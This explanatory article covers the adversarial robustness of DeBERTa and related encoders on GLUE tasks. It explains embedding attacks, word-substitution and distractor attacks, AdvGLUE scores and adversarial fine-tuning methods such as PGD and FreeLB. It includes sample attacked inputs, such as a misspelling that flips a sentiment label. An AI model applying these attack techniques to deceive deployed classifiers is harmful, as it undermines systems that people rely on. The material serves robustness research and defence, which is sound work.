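# Adversarial robustness of DeBERTa and similar language models fine-tuned on GLUE tasks

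## What are DeBERTa, the GLUE tasks and an adversarial perturbation?

DeBERTa is a family of language models that Microsoft researchers have published since 2020. After some further training, a DeBERTa model reads a sentence or a pair of sentences and assigns a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a line from a film review. It does not normally write text as a chatbot does. Researchers usually measure how well it assigns labels on GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of nine English tasks from 2018. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the model's label wrong while the right label stays the same. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving the right label despite such changes.

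### From text to a label

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, which in the base size of DeBERTa is a vector of 768 numbers. If each word of "I like this funny movie" is one token, the sentence becomes seven tokens, including one marker at each end, and therefore 5,376 numbers.

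These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base size and 24 in the large one. For every pair of tokens, each layer computes an attention weight that sets how much one token influences the other. The layer then uses these weights to mix the vectors, so after the last layer the vector for "funny" depends on the words around it. A network that turns text into context-dependent vectors is called an encoder.

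The encoder learns most of its parameters in pretraining, on large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT, the 2018 encoder that DeBERTa builds on, learned by masked language modelling, in which the training procedure hides 15% of the tokens and the model predicts them from the rest.

Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model to one task using that task's labelled examples. The usual method adds a classification layer that takes the last layer's vector for the marker at the start of the input and turns it into one score per label. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), a study of BERT on four GLUE tasks, this layer is the only addition to the pretrained network. With two labels and vectors of 768 numbers, it has 1,538 parameters, a tiny share of a model with tens of millions. Training adjusts the pretrained parameters along with the new ones, in small steps. For tasks that compare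 two sentences, the model receives both as one sequence with a marker between them.

### DeBERTa and DeBERTa-v3

BERT has to represent where a word stands as well as which word it is, and it does so by adding a position vector to the word's embedding. After the addition there is only one vector, with both kinds of information in it. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, kept them apart. Each token has a content vector, and a second set of vectors represents the distance between two tokens. The attention score between token *i* and token *j* is then a sum of three products:

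$$A_{i,j} = Q^c_i \cdot K^c_j \;+\; Q^c_i \cdot K^r_{\delta(i,j)} \;+\; K^c_j \cdot Q^r_{\delta(j,i)}$$

Here *Q* and *K* are learned projections of the vectors, *c* stands for content, *r* for relative position, and δ(*i*,*j*) for the distance from one token to the other. The first product compares the content of the two words. The other two let the content of one word interact with its distance from the other. The paper's example is "deep" and "learning", which depend on each other much more when they are side by side than when they are in different sentences. A fourth product, of position with position, would add little when positions are relative, so DeBERTa leaves it out.

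Relative distance alone is sometimes not enough. In "a new store opened beside the new mall", both nouns follow "new" at the same distance, yet only "store" is the subject. DeBERTa therefore also uses absolute positions, which it adds after all the layers, just before the model predicts the hidden words. The individual components have only a modest effect on performance on a GLUE task. When He and colleagues removed the content-to-position product from a base-size model, accuracy on MNLI, the largest GLUE task, fell from 86.3% to 85.9%.

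DeBERTa represents a word's content separately from its relative position, so perturbing the input embeddings with a small vector changes the content representations but not the relative positions.

DeBERTa-v3 keeps this architecture but changes the pretraining. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) swaps masked language modelling for replaced token detection, a method from an earlier encoder, ELECTRA, that trains two networks. The smaller network, the generator, predicts hidden tokens as BERT does, and its predictions go into the text in place of the originals. The main network, the discriminator, classifies each token in the resulting text as original or replaced. Since the generator's predictions are often plausible, the discriminator has to learn fine differences between words that fit the same slot. Only the discriminator is then fine-tuned.

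ELECTRA's generator and discriminator share one table of embeddings, but their training tasks conflict. Filling in hidden words pulls the embeddings of similar words together, while spotting replaced words pushes them apart. DeBERTa-v3 gives the discriminator the generator's embeddings plus its own correction, and prevents the discriminator's training signal from changing the generator's embeddings. The average cosine similarity between the discriminator's embeddings, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.29 under this scheme and 0.02 with full sharing. With the same small pretraining budget, the base-size model's accuracy on MNLI was 86.3% for the original DeBERTa, 88.8% with replaced token detection and full sharing, and 89.3% with the new scheme.

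This history matters for robustness because many text attacks swap a word for a similar one, which is close to what the generator does in pretraining. *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness* (Zhao and Mao, 2023) argues that models such as DeBERTa-v3 should therefore have more robust representations than BERT. This is plausible, but pretraining replacements only have to fit the context, whereas an attacker picks the replacement that does the most damage to a particular classifier.

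DeBERTa-v3 also has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for the first DeBERTa base model. The embedding table of DeBERTa-v3-base has about 98 million parameters, more than the 86 million in the rest of the network.

### The GLUE tasks

In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled the benchmark from existing datasets and deliberately included some with little training data. Seven of the nine tasks recur in work on robustness. The sizes and label counts below come from the dataset card on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. Development examples are labelled examples held out from training. The majority-class rate is the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the most common label. The rates for SST-2 and RTE, and the zero for CoLA, are the majority baselines in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. The rates for MRPC and QQP are the class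 shares reported in *GLUE*. The rates for MNLI and QNLI are approximate because *GLUE* describes these tasks only as balanced across classes.

| Task | Question, with an example | Labels | Training examples | Development examples | Metric | Majority-class rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is this line from a film review positive or negative? "A warm and very funny film." → positive | 2 | 67,349 | 872 | Accuracy | 51% |
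| CoLA | Is this acceptable English? "I gave Jack Ed's picture of myself." → unacceptable | 2 | 8,551 | 1,043 | Matthews correlation | 0 (as Matthews correlation) |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? "The firm cut 200 jobs on Monday." / "On Monday the company laid off 200 people." → equivalent | 2 | 3,668 | 408 | Accuracy and F1 | 68% |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? "How do I learn to swim?" / "How long does it take to learn to swim?" → not duplicate | 2 | 363,846 | 40,430 | Accuracy and F1 | 63% |
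| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? "There is a unique relief of the queen…" / "A relief which depicts the queen can be seen…" → entailment | 3 | 392,702 | 9,815 matched, 9,832 mismatched | Accuracy | about 33% |
| QNLI | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? "What was the population of the Dutch Republic before this emigration?" / a sentence that breaks off just before the figure → not entailment | 2 | 104,743 | 5,463 | Accuracy | about 50% |
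| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? "The museum reopened in May after two years of repairs." / "The museum closed for good." → not entailment | 2 | 2,490 | 277 | Accuracy | 53% |

The CoLA and MNLI examples come from a copy of the data on Hugging Face, though the MNLI pair is shortened here. The QNLI pair appears in *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). The other four examples are made up to match the format of their tasks.

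MNLI, QNLI and RTE are all entailment tasks, but only MNLI has three labels. RTE combines several older datasets, some of which distinguished "neutral" from "contradiction", and GLUE merges those two labels into "not entailment". MNLI's development data has a matched part, drawn from the same kinds of sources as the training data, such as fiction or government reports, and a mismatched part, drawn from other kinds. When a study doesn't specify the part, its MNLI score is usually for the matched one.

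Both DeBERTa papers list 108,000 training examples for QNLI, but the current dataset has 104,743. The larger figure is probably the size of an early release, which Wang and colleagues withdrew because a flaw made the task easier than intended. Small differences between old and new QNLI scores therefore mean little.

MNLI has 158 times as many training examples as RTE. Its development set is also larger, so its scores can measure smaller differences in performance. One example changes the score by 0.01 percentage points on matched MNLI and by 0.36 on RTE.

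The majority-class rates matter more for robustness than for ordinary evaluation, because no attack can lower the score of a classifier that ignores its input. Such a classifier scores about 68% on MRPC by answering "equivalent" every time, so a model that scores 68% there under attack may be useless. No constant answer scores that high on QNLI. The F1 score, which combines the share of "equivalent" answers that are right with the share of equivalent pairs found, does not remove the problem, since the constant answer earns an F1 of about 0.81 on MRPC. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* accordingly gives 0.75 as the majority baseline for the average of F1 and accuracy.

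CoLA's metric, the Matthews correlation, does remove it. This metric uses the counts of the four possible outcomes of a two-label decision: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect classifier has a Matthews correlation of 1. One that always answers "acceptable" scores 0 by convention, although it is right on every acceptable sentence. Suppose that 690 of 1,000 sentences are acceptable, and that a model gets 90% of those right and 70% of the others. Its accuracy is 84%, but its Matthews correlation is only 0.61. Papers often multiply the coefficient by 100, which makes it look like a percentage, but a CoLA score of 61 does not mean 61% accuracy. A successful attack can even push the score below 0, which means that the model's answers match the correct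 labels less often than chance would predict.

Most robustness studies leave out the remaining two tasks, STS-B and WNLI. In STS-B, the model rates the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5. Because this is a regression task, an attack has no label to flip, and accuracy before and after the attack has no obvious meaning. In WNLI, the model decides whether a sentence still follows when a noun replaces its pronoun. WNLI has only 635 training and 71 development examples, and some development sentences also occur in the training data with the opposite label, so a model that memorises its training examples gets them wrong.

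GLUE is long out of date as a measure of progress in language understanding. *SuperGLUE* (2019) judged it unsuitable for that purpose and introduced a harder successor. GLUE remains a common test bed for fine-tuning methods, as in *Expert Pyramid Tuning* (2026). High scores on unaltered text are convenient for studying attacks, because a fall from 95% is easier to interpret than a fall from 60%. In the DeBERTa-v3 paper, He and colleagues report that the large version of the model scores between 91.8% and 96.9% on the six tasks that use accuracy, and 0.753 on CoLA.

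### Clean and attacked accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the model classifies correctly, meaning that *f*(*x*) = *y* for classifier *f*, example *x* and true label *y*. Attacked accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack has changed each *x* to *x′*, meaning that *f*(*x′*) = *y*.

Clean and attacked accuracy are directly comparable only if they are measured on the same examples. An example that the model already got wrong normally stays wrong under attack, so the difference between the two figures is the share of examples that the attack changed from right to wrong. A model with 90% clean and 30% attacked accuracy has lost two thirds of its correct answers. Attacked accuracy can also fall far below the majority-class rate, even to zero, because the attacker tries to cause a wrong answer on every example.

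A model's accuracy under attack can't be interpreted unless the attack is named, because attacks differ in what they may change, how extensively they search and what information about the model they require.

### Three ways of attacking

An embedding attack leaves the text alone. It waits until the model has converted "I like this funny movie" into its 5,376 numbers and adds a small amount to each. With *E*(*x*) for the embeddings and δ for the addition, the attacker looks for

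$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f(E(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where ℓ is the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, and ε is the perturbation radius, the largest change the attack may make. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which each number should move. In the simplest version, which Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022), in *A3T*, describe among the standard methods, every number moves by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead and returns to the permitted radius after each.

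The meaning of a radius depends on its norm, the rule for measuring the size of the perturbation. Under the maximum norm, no number may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, ε limits the length of the whole perturbation vector. If all 5,376 numbers change by 0.01, the perturbation has size 0.01 under the maximum norm and 0.73 under the Euclidean norm. Embedding lengths also vary between words and between models, as He and colleagues note in the first DeBERTa paper, so the same perturbation can be large relative to one word's vector and small relative to another's.

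To compute the gradient, the attacker needs the model's weights, the true label and a way to feed vectors into the model, bypassing the tokenizer. Someone who can only type text into a classifier may know the label but lacks the other two. The altered vectors usually match no token in the vocabulary, so no sentence would produce them. The method is attractive because one forward and one backward pass through the network give the direction in which to change every number in the vectors, which takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training.

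Some text attacks search for word changes that make a particular model fail. Zhao and Mao illustrate word replacement by changing "I like this funny movie" to "I enjoy this funny film". A typical search first ranks the words by their importance to the model's decision, then tries replacements for the most important ones and keeps those that push the model towards a wrong label. The replacements may be synonyms, words that another language model predicts for that position, or misspellings such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Finding a combination that works can take hundreds to thousands of queries for a single example.

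Many of these searches do not need access to the model's weights. The attacker submits text, reads the model's probabilities and tries again. Others use gradients to guide word choice, so they need the same access to the weights as an embedding attack. Both kinds produce a real sentence that anyone could type, but it counts as a fair attack only if the true label has not changed. The search does not guarantee this. Replacing "movie" with "film" is harmless, but the nearest neighbour of a word can also be its opposite, and then the model may be right to change its answer.

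The third method tests a model on a fixed set of attacked examples. The main set for GLUE is AdvGLUE, which Wang and colleagues built in the *Adversarial GLUE* project and had people check. One entry adds a meaningless web link to the end of the question about the population of the Dutch Republic. The sentence paired with the question still lacks the answer, but three other classifiers, built on BERT and its successor RoBERTa, classified it as containing the answer once the link was added.

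This test requires no knowledge of the model, not even its probabilities, because the examples were found earlier by searching against other models. The results are therefore repeatable, and many models can be compared on the same sentences. However, the examples are not the worst ones for DeBERTa. A low score shows a real weakness, but a high score may only show that DeBERTa makes mistakes on different inputs from BERT and RoBERTa, and a search against DeBERTa itself could still succeed.

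## How vulnerable is DeBERTa after ordinary fine-tuning?

After ordinary fine-tuning, DeBERTa is accurate on clean text but gets about two in five AdvGLUE examples wrong. In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested the large version of the original 2020 DeBERTa, not DeBERTa-v3. It averaged 92.67 on five GLUE tasks and 60.86 on the AdvGLUE examples for those tasks. That was still the best AdvGLUE average among the six pretrained models they fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

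### How Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE

Most of the examples come from the development sets of SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. Wang and colleagues used the full sets for SST-2 and RTE and sampled 1,000 cases from each of the other three. They left out CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, because it had no well-defined automatic attack. Changing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, which changes the correct label.

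Of the 14 attack methods used, five change individual words, five rewrite or extend whole sentences, and four supply examples that people wrote, either one by one or through templates.

The word-level methods need a model to search against. Wang and colleagues used three models fine-tuned on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Four of the methods each make one kind of change. One misspells words, and the other three replace them with words that have similar vectors, words predicted by BERT, or words from a dictionary of meanings. The fifth, CompAttack, combines these options. It searches for a small change to the embeddings but keeps the result close to permitted misspellings and replacements, so the output is real text.

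One favourable review in SST-2 contains the words "The primitive force of this film seems to bubble up". When the attack changed "bubble" to "bybble", the three models' predictions switched from positive to negative.

In a sentence-level example from MNLI, the premise has Severn telling someone "You and your friends are not welcome here", which entails the hypothesis "Severn said the people were not welcome there". When the attack added "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis, the models predicted "contradiction".

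Some of the human-written examples come from ANLI, an earlier dataset. To build it, people wrote sentence pairs to fool a model, researchers retrained the model on those pairs, and people then wrote harder ones. One premise describes Kamila Filipcikova, a Slovakian fashion model who has twice been on the cover of Vogue Italia. The hypothesis is "Filipcikova lives in Italy." The premise doesn't establish whether she does, so the right label is "neutral", but the language models again answered "contradiction".

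Automatically generated examples then had to pass several filters. Wang and colleagues kept an example built against one of the three models only if it also fooled the other two. Word-level attacks could change at most 15% of the words, and for sentence-level attacks they kept the examples that an automatic measure rated closest in meaning to the original. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example, and at least four had to choose the original label. These filters removed roughly nine in ten successful attacks. Human-written examples and those with an added distraction, such as "and true is true", skipped the human check because Wang and colleagues considered their labels reliable. The finished test set has 4,978 examples.

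### DeBERTa's scores

The table compares DeBERTa with five other models after ordinary fine-tuning. ALBERT is an encoder whose layers share one set of weights, and T5 writes its label as text. The five task columns give accuracy on AdvGLUE, using only the matched part of MNLI. The averages also include the mismatched part and the F1 score on QQP. The last row gives the majority-class rates, calculated from AdvGLUE's label counts with both parts of MNLI combined.

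| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 92.67 | 60.86 | 57.89 | 60.43 | 58.36 | 57.85 | 78.95 |
| ALBERT-XXL | 91.87 | 59.22 | 66.83 | 56.40 | 51.83 | 63.84 | 73.03 |
| T5-large | 90.39 | 56.82 | 60.56 | 63.03 | 48.43 | 57.64 | 62.83 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.44 | 50.21 | 58.52 | 57.11 | 50.78 | 52.48 | 45.39 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.16 | 41.69 | 58.59 | 61.37 | 14.62 | 57.54 | 23.03 |
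| BERT-large | 85.76 | 33.68 | 33.03 | 37.91 | 28.72 | 39.77 | 40.46 |
| Majority-class rate | – | – | 58.5 | 70.4 | 37.9 | 59.3 | 59.5 |

On clean text, DeBERTa's accuracy is above 90% on all five tasks. On AdvGLUE, it drops by 11 percentage points on RTE and by 32 to 38 on the other four. Its AdvGLUE average of 60.86 is weaker than it sounds, because its scores on SST-2, QQP and QNLI are lower than it would get by always giving the same answer. DeBERTa may still be using the text in these tasks, since the selection of AdvGLUE examples favoured ones that push models towards the wrong label.

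The GLUE average covers the full development sets, but AdvGLUE contains mainly examples that had already fooled three other models and so are more likely than most to fool a fourth. The 31.81-point gap between the two averages therefore does not measure the share of correct answers that an attack would flip on ordinary sentences.

DeBERTa's accuracy also varies widely by attack type. Each score below is an average over the tasks where Wang and colleagues used that attack.

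| Kind of example | Test examples | DeBERTa-large | ALBERT-XXL | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 933 | 74.87 | 67.61 | 57.19 |
| Replacements with similar word vectors | 431 | 65.07 | 66.71 | 56.54 |
| Replacements that BERT predicts from context | 324 | 68.02 | 73.49 | 60.47 |
| Replacements from a dictionary of meanings | 496 | 65.30 | 70.36 | 49.81 |
| Combined word changes | 362 | 62.54 | 59.52 | 55.92 |
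| Changed sentence structure | 672 | 57.41 | 63.76 | 50.49 |
| Added distractions | 1,013 | 47.22 | 49.14 | 41.89 |
| Human-written: order of events and negation | 303 | 45.08 | 45.55 | 37.78 |
| Human-written: numerical reasoning | 194 | 52.06 | 39.69 | 28.35 |
| Human-written: ANLI | 193 | 22.80 | 26.94 | 16.58 |
| Human-written: false answers to a question | 57 | 54.39 | 43.86 | 35.09 |

The 22.80 on ANLI is the most striking figure, since guessing among three labels would give about 33. But it is weak evidence of how DeBERTa handles small perturbations. People wrote the Filipcikova pair to be difficult, and it requires careful inference. It is not an altered version of an easier pair that DeBERTa got right. The numerical items likewise test whether a model can reason about quantities.

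Added distractions are better evidence of the relevant kind of fragility because they leave the original words intact and add only irrelevant text. DeBERTa still gets fewer than half of these examples right, and anyone can add a web link or a pointless clause without access to the model. But the score doesn't measure how often a random link would flip a random answer. BERT-large scores only 24.16 on the distractions, which is implausibly low for unselected sentences, so these examples had probably also already fooled the attacked models.

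### What the ranking can show

The selection of examples puts BERT-large and RoBERTa-large at a disadvantage. The examples were chosen to fool models that differ from the two in the table only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Some of DeBERTa's 27-point lead over BERT and 11-point lead over RoBERTa must come from this.

Comparisons with ALBERT, T5 and ELECTRA are fairer because the attacks targeted none of them. DeBERTa leads ALBERT by only 1.64 points, a small gap given that each model has one reported score and RTE has only 304 test examples. ALBERT does better on SST-2 and QNLI, and on five of the seven kinds of automatically generated change. I would call the two models tied if DeBERTa did not have such a large advantage on MNLI and numerical reasoning.

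Wang and colleagues address the objection that a model could rank highly merely by making different mistakes from BERT and RoBERTa. They point to ELECTRA, which scores 8.5 points below RoBERTa even though nobody attacked it. This shows that a different model is not automatically safe. However, ELECTRA's accuracy on SST-2, QQP and QNLI is within one point of DeBERTa's, and its whole deficit comes from MNLI and RTE. It scores 23.03% on RTE, which has only two labels, so reversing every answer would have raised its score to 76.97%. Strongly misleading examples could cause such a low score, but so could a mistake in matching the model's outputs to the labels. ELECTRA is therefore weak evidence about how much the selection favours DeBERTa.

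Parameter count does not explain the ranking. BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-large have almost the same architecture and number of parameters, yet their averages range from 33.68 to 50.21. T5-large has about twice as many parameters as RoBERTa-large but scores below ALBERT-XXL, which has the fewest of the six. But ALBERT's layers are unusually wide, so it does far more computation per token than a typical model with as many parameters.

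Pretraining probably matters more. RoBERTa is essentially BERT trained for longer on much more text, and it beats BERT by 16.5 points on AdvGLUE but only 5.7 on GLUE. The selection of adversarial examples can't easily explain the larger gain on AdvGLUE, because two of the three attacked models were based on RoBERTa and only one on BERT.

The evidence on the pretraining task is mixed. Zhao and Mao argue that replaced token detection should help against word swaps. If so, ELECTRA, which introduced the method, should do well, but it scores below RoBERTa on every kind of word replacement. Yet DeBERTa-v3-large, also pretrained with replaced token detection, has reached 66.9 on AdvGLUE after ordinary fine-tuning. These models also differ in data, architecture and training time, so comparing the finished models cannot isolate the effect of any one factor, including DeBERTa's separate treatment of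 content and position.

### Newer encoders

These results are now several years old. The official AdvGLUE leaderboard still listed DeBERTa third in October 2025, and the top entry, which scored 65.45, dated from July 2022. The robust fine-tuning methods SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT all ranked below DeBERTa, but they started from BERT or RoBERTa.

ModernBERT, an encoder from late 2024, is an obvious candidate to replace DeBERTa, but no AdvGLUE score for it appears to have been published. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) found that DeBERTaV3 still performed better overall on clean-text benchmarks and learned more from the same amount of data. ModernBERT's main advantages were speed and support for long inputs.

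The closest evidence on attacks comes from a different task, detecting AI-written text. In *Modeling the Attack* (2025), a ModernBERT detector handled simple character changes well but struggled with paraphrases. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, it caught only about 51% of paraphrased AI texts. The detector had been trained on attacked examples, so a ModernBERT with ordinary fine-tuning might do worse. The result does not show how ModernBERT would compare with DeBERTa on GLUE tasks.

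### Large language models

Large language models have done better than DeBERTa on AdvGLUE without any fine-tuning on its tasks. *DecodingTrust* (2023) gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 a description of each task and asked for a label. With the best prompt for each, GPT-4 averaged 78.41 and GPT-3.5 averaged 67.37. DeBERTa would average 61.0 by the same calculation, which uses only accuracy and counts the two parts of MNLI separately.

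GPT-4 was less accurate than DeBERTa on clean text, at 88.32, but lost only 9.9 points under attack. Its advantage was largest on examples that require reasoning. It got about 63% of the ANLI items right, compared with DeBERTa's 23%, and 91% of the misspelled items, compared with 75%. GPT-4 still got about a third of the items with distractions wrong.

*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison, tested a DeBERTa-large that had been fine-tuned only to judge entailment, and applied it to sentiment without further training. The model got 66.9% of the SST-2 examples in AdvGLUE's small development set wrong, against 39.9% for ChatGPT. Its score is not comparable with that of a DeBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2.

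GPT-4's good result also depended on where the examples came from. *DecodingTrust* built a new set, AdvGLUE++, by running five word-level attacks against three open language models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. GPT-4's accuracy fell to between 55.64% and 63.34%, depending on which model the attack had targeted. On QQP examples built against Alpaca, it was 23.14%. Some of the word swaps may have changed the right answer, a problem that AdvGLUE's human check was designed to catch. Even so, the drop suggests that AdvGLUE understates the vulnerability of models unlike the ones it was built against, and DeBERTa may be one of them.

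*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) combines AdvGLUE's development set and AdvGLUE++ into one robustness score. DeepSeek Chat scored 67.18, Gemini 2.0 Flash 65.69, Grok 3 65.00, GPT-4o 62.59 and Llama 3.1-8B 57.48. These scores cannot be compared directly with DeBERTa's 60.86 because they include the harder examples of AdvGLUE++, for which DeBERTa has no comparable published score.

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, studied what happens to language models when compression replaces their large weight matrices with products of smaller ones. They reported how many points each model lost between GLUE and AdvGLUE++:

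| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.14 | 9.90 | 4.70 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 18.78 | 37.51 | 6.80 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 26.2 | 63.9 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, heavily compressed | 0.015 | 0.020 | 2.33 |

The larger model loses more accuracy in both families, and compression almost eliminates the loss. Asante and colleagues interpret this smaller loss as a gain in robustness. But a model near chance on clean text has little accuracy to lose, and one that always gives the same answer loses almost none. Without the accuracies themselves, readers can't tell whether a drop of 0.02 points reflects robustness or failure at the task.

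No separate AdvGLUE results seem to be available for the leading language models of 2026. New scores would also be harder to interpret than GPT-4's, because the AdvGLUE team released the labeled test set in January 2024, and later models may have seen the answers in training.

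## How does adversarial fine-tuning work?

Adversarial fine-tuning attacks the model throughout training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks do less damage. Most methods use embedding attacks, which require little enough compute to repeat at every update.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary fine-tuning looks for the weights, written θ, that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each example's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within a given radius. They worked on images. For embeddings, the objective becomes

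$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(E(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximization is the embedding attack, which finds the perturbation that most increases the loss while the weights stay fixed. Training then performs the outer minimization by holding the perturbations fixed and updating the weights to reduce the loss.

The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right label. On a two-label task, a worst-case loss below 0.69 means the right label has a probability above 50% everywhere within the radius, so no permitted perturbation can make the model choose the wrong label. This guarantee covers only the examples in the sum and the chosen radius and norm, and a synonym swap can move an embedding much further than a typical radius allows.

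Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network like DeBERTa, so training relies on an approximate search. The search could get stuck at a weak perturbation and miss a much stronger one nearby. To test this, Mądry and colleagues attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points each and found that the final losses clustered tightly. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) ran a smaller test on RoBERTa's embeddings, and the search again reached almost the same loss from each of 100 random starts. Neither test rules out an isolated perturbation that gradients don't lead to, but a gradient-based attacker would also struggle to find one.

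The outer minimization also needs justification, since the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem allows training to treat the perturbation as fixed during an update if the loss is smooth and the perturbation exactly maximizes it. Neither condition held for the image networks, but their loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

### One training update

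Suppose the training example is "I like this funny movie", with the label "positive". An update with PGD goes as follows.

1. Look up the embeddings, which gives the 5,376 numbers from earlier.
2. Add a starting perturbation, usually small random numbers.
3. Run the perturbed embeddings through the network and compute the loss. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105.
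4. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the 5,376 numbers.
5. Move the perturbation a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If it is now larger than the radius allows, project it back.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a chosen number of times.
7. Run the network on the final perturbed embeddings, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and change the weights to lower the loss.

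Training processes examples in batches and discards the perturbations after each update. When a sentence appears again, the attack computes a new perturbation from scratch against the updated model. A fixed set of attacked examples would not adapt as the model changes.

The simplest attack takes only one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for images as the fast gradient sign method:

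$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{E(x)}\, \ell(f_\theta(E(x)),y)\big)$$

The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to its sign, +1 or −1. If the loss is linear near the example, this gives the perturbation that raises the loss the most within the allowed size. A perturbation δ then changes the loss by the dot product of δ and the gradient. The maximum norm limits each entry of δ to size ε, so the dot product is largest when every entry has size ε and the same sign as the matching gradient entry.

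The loss can rise a lot even when ε is tiny, because thousands of small changes all increase it. Random changes mostly cancel out, so adding noise to the embeddings is a poor substitute for attacking them. If all 5,376 gradient entries had the same size, the sign method would raise a linear loss about 73 times as much as a typical random choice of signs.

PGD repeats the step and corrects the direction each time:

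$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, \ell(f_\theta(E(x)+\delta_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection. Under the maximum norm, projection clips each number in the perturbation separately. For example, with a radius of 0.01 and a step size of 0.005, a step that would raise a number from 0.008 to 0.013 is clipped to 0.010. Under the Euclidean norm, the step usually follows the gradient divided by its length, and projection shrinks the whole perturbation vector if it is longer than the radius.

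Taking several gradient steps matters most at large perturbation radii, where the loss is no longer close to linear. Mądry and colleagues found that image networks trained on one-step attacks with a large radius resisted only those attacks and had no robustness against PGD. At small radii, the one-step method found nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

Methods also differ in whether the weight update includes the clean example. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and attacked losses equal weight. The objective above uses only the attacked loss, so the model may never train on a sentence's true embeddings.

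### Why the scale of the embeddings matters

Two years after the sign method, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied adversarial training to word embeddings in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. Their attack also took a single step, but it scaled the gradient to a Euclidean length of ε instead of keeping only the signs. They intended it to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to serve as a defence, since an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

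Image pixels have a fixed range, but a text model's embeddings can change during training. When adversarial fine-tuning perturbs the embeddings, the model can therefore make any fixed perturbation insignificant by making the embeddings longer. For example, a perturbation of length 0.5 is half the length of a vector of length 1, but only a twentieth of the length of a vector of length 10. The loss under attack would then fall even if the model had learned nothing useful about resisting changes in meaning.

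Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings before perturbing them, so that a model could not weaken the perturbation's effect by learning larger embeddings. They subtracted the average embedding and divided by the standard deviation, weighting each word by its frequency in the training data. Multiplying every embedding by ten therefore leaves the normalised vectors unchanged.

DeBERTa's adversarial fine-tuning method, scale-invariant fine-tuning, normalises the word embeddings, adds a perturbation to the normalised vectors, and trains the model to make the same prediction with and without the perturbation. Pengcheng He and colleagues added the normalisation because they observed that embedding lengths vary more in models with billions of parameters, which makes adversarial training unstable. They report that normalisation helped larger models more.

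However, they used the method only on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa and only for SuperGLUE. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-large without it to get their published GLUE scores, so those scores are not evidence that the method makes DeBERTa robust.

### FreeLB

PGD computes a gradient at every step but uses only the final perturbation to train the weights. The work at the earlier steps serves only to find that perturbation. FreeLB uses all of it. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also give the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost, so FreeLB collects the weight gradients along the way and applies their average in a single update. With *K* steps, it approximately minimises

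$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \ell\big(f_\theta(E(x)+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

The model thus trains on *K* versions of each sentence, from the small random starting perturbation to progressively stronger ones. An earlier "free" method, FreeAT, updated the weights after every step, so each new perturbation was based on a model that had already changed. FreeLB avoids this problem by updating the weights only after all *K* steps.

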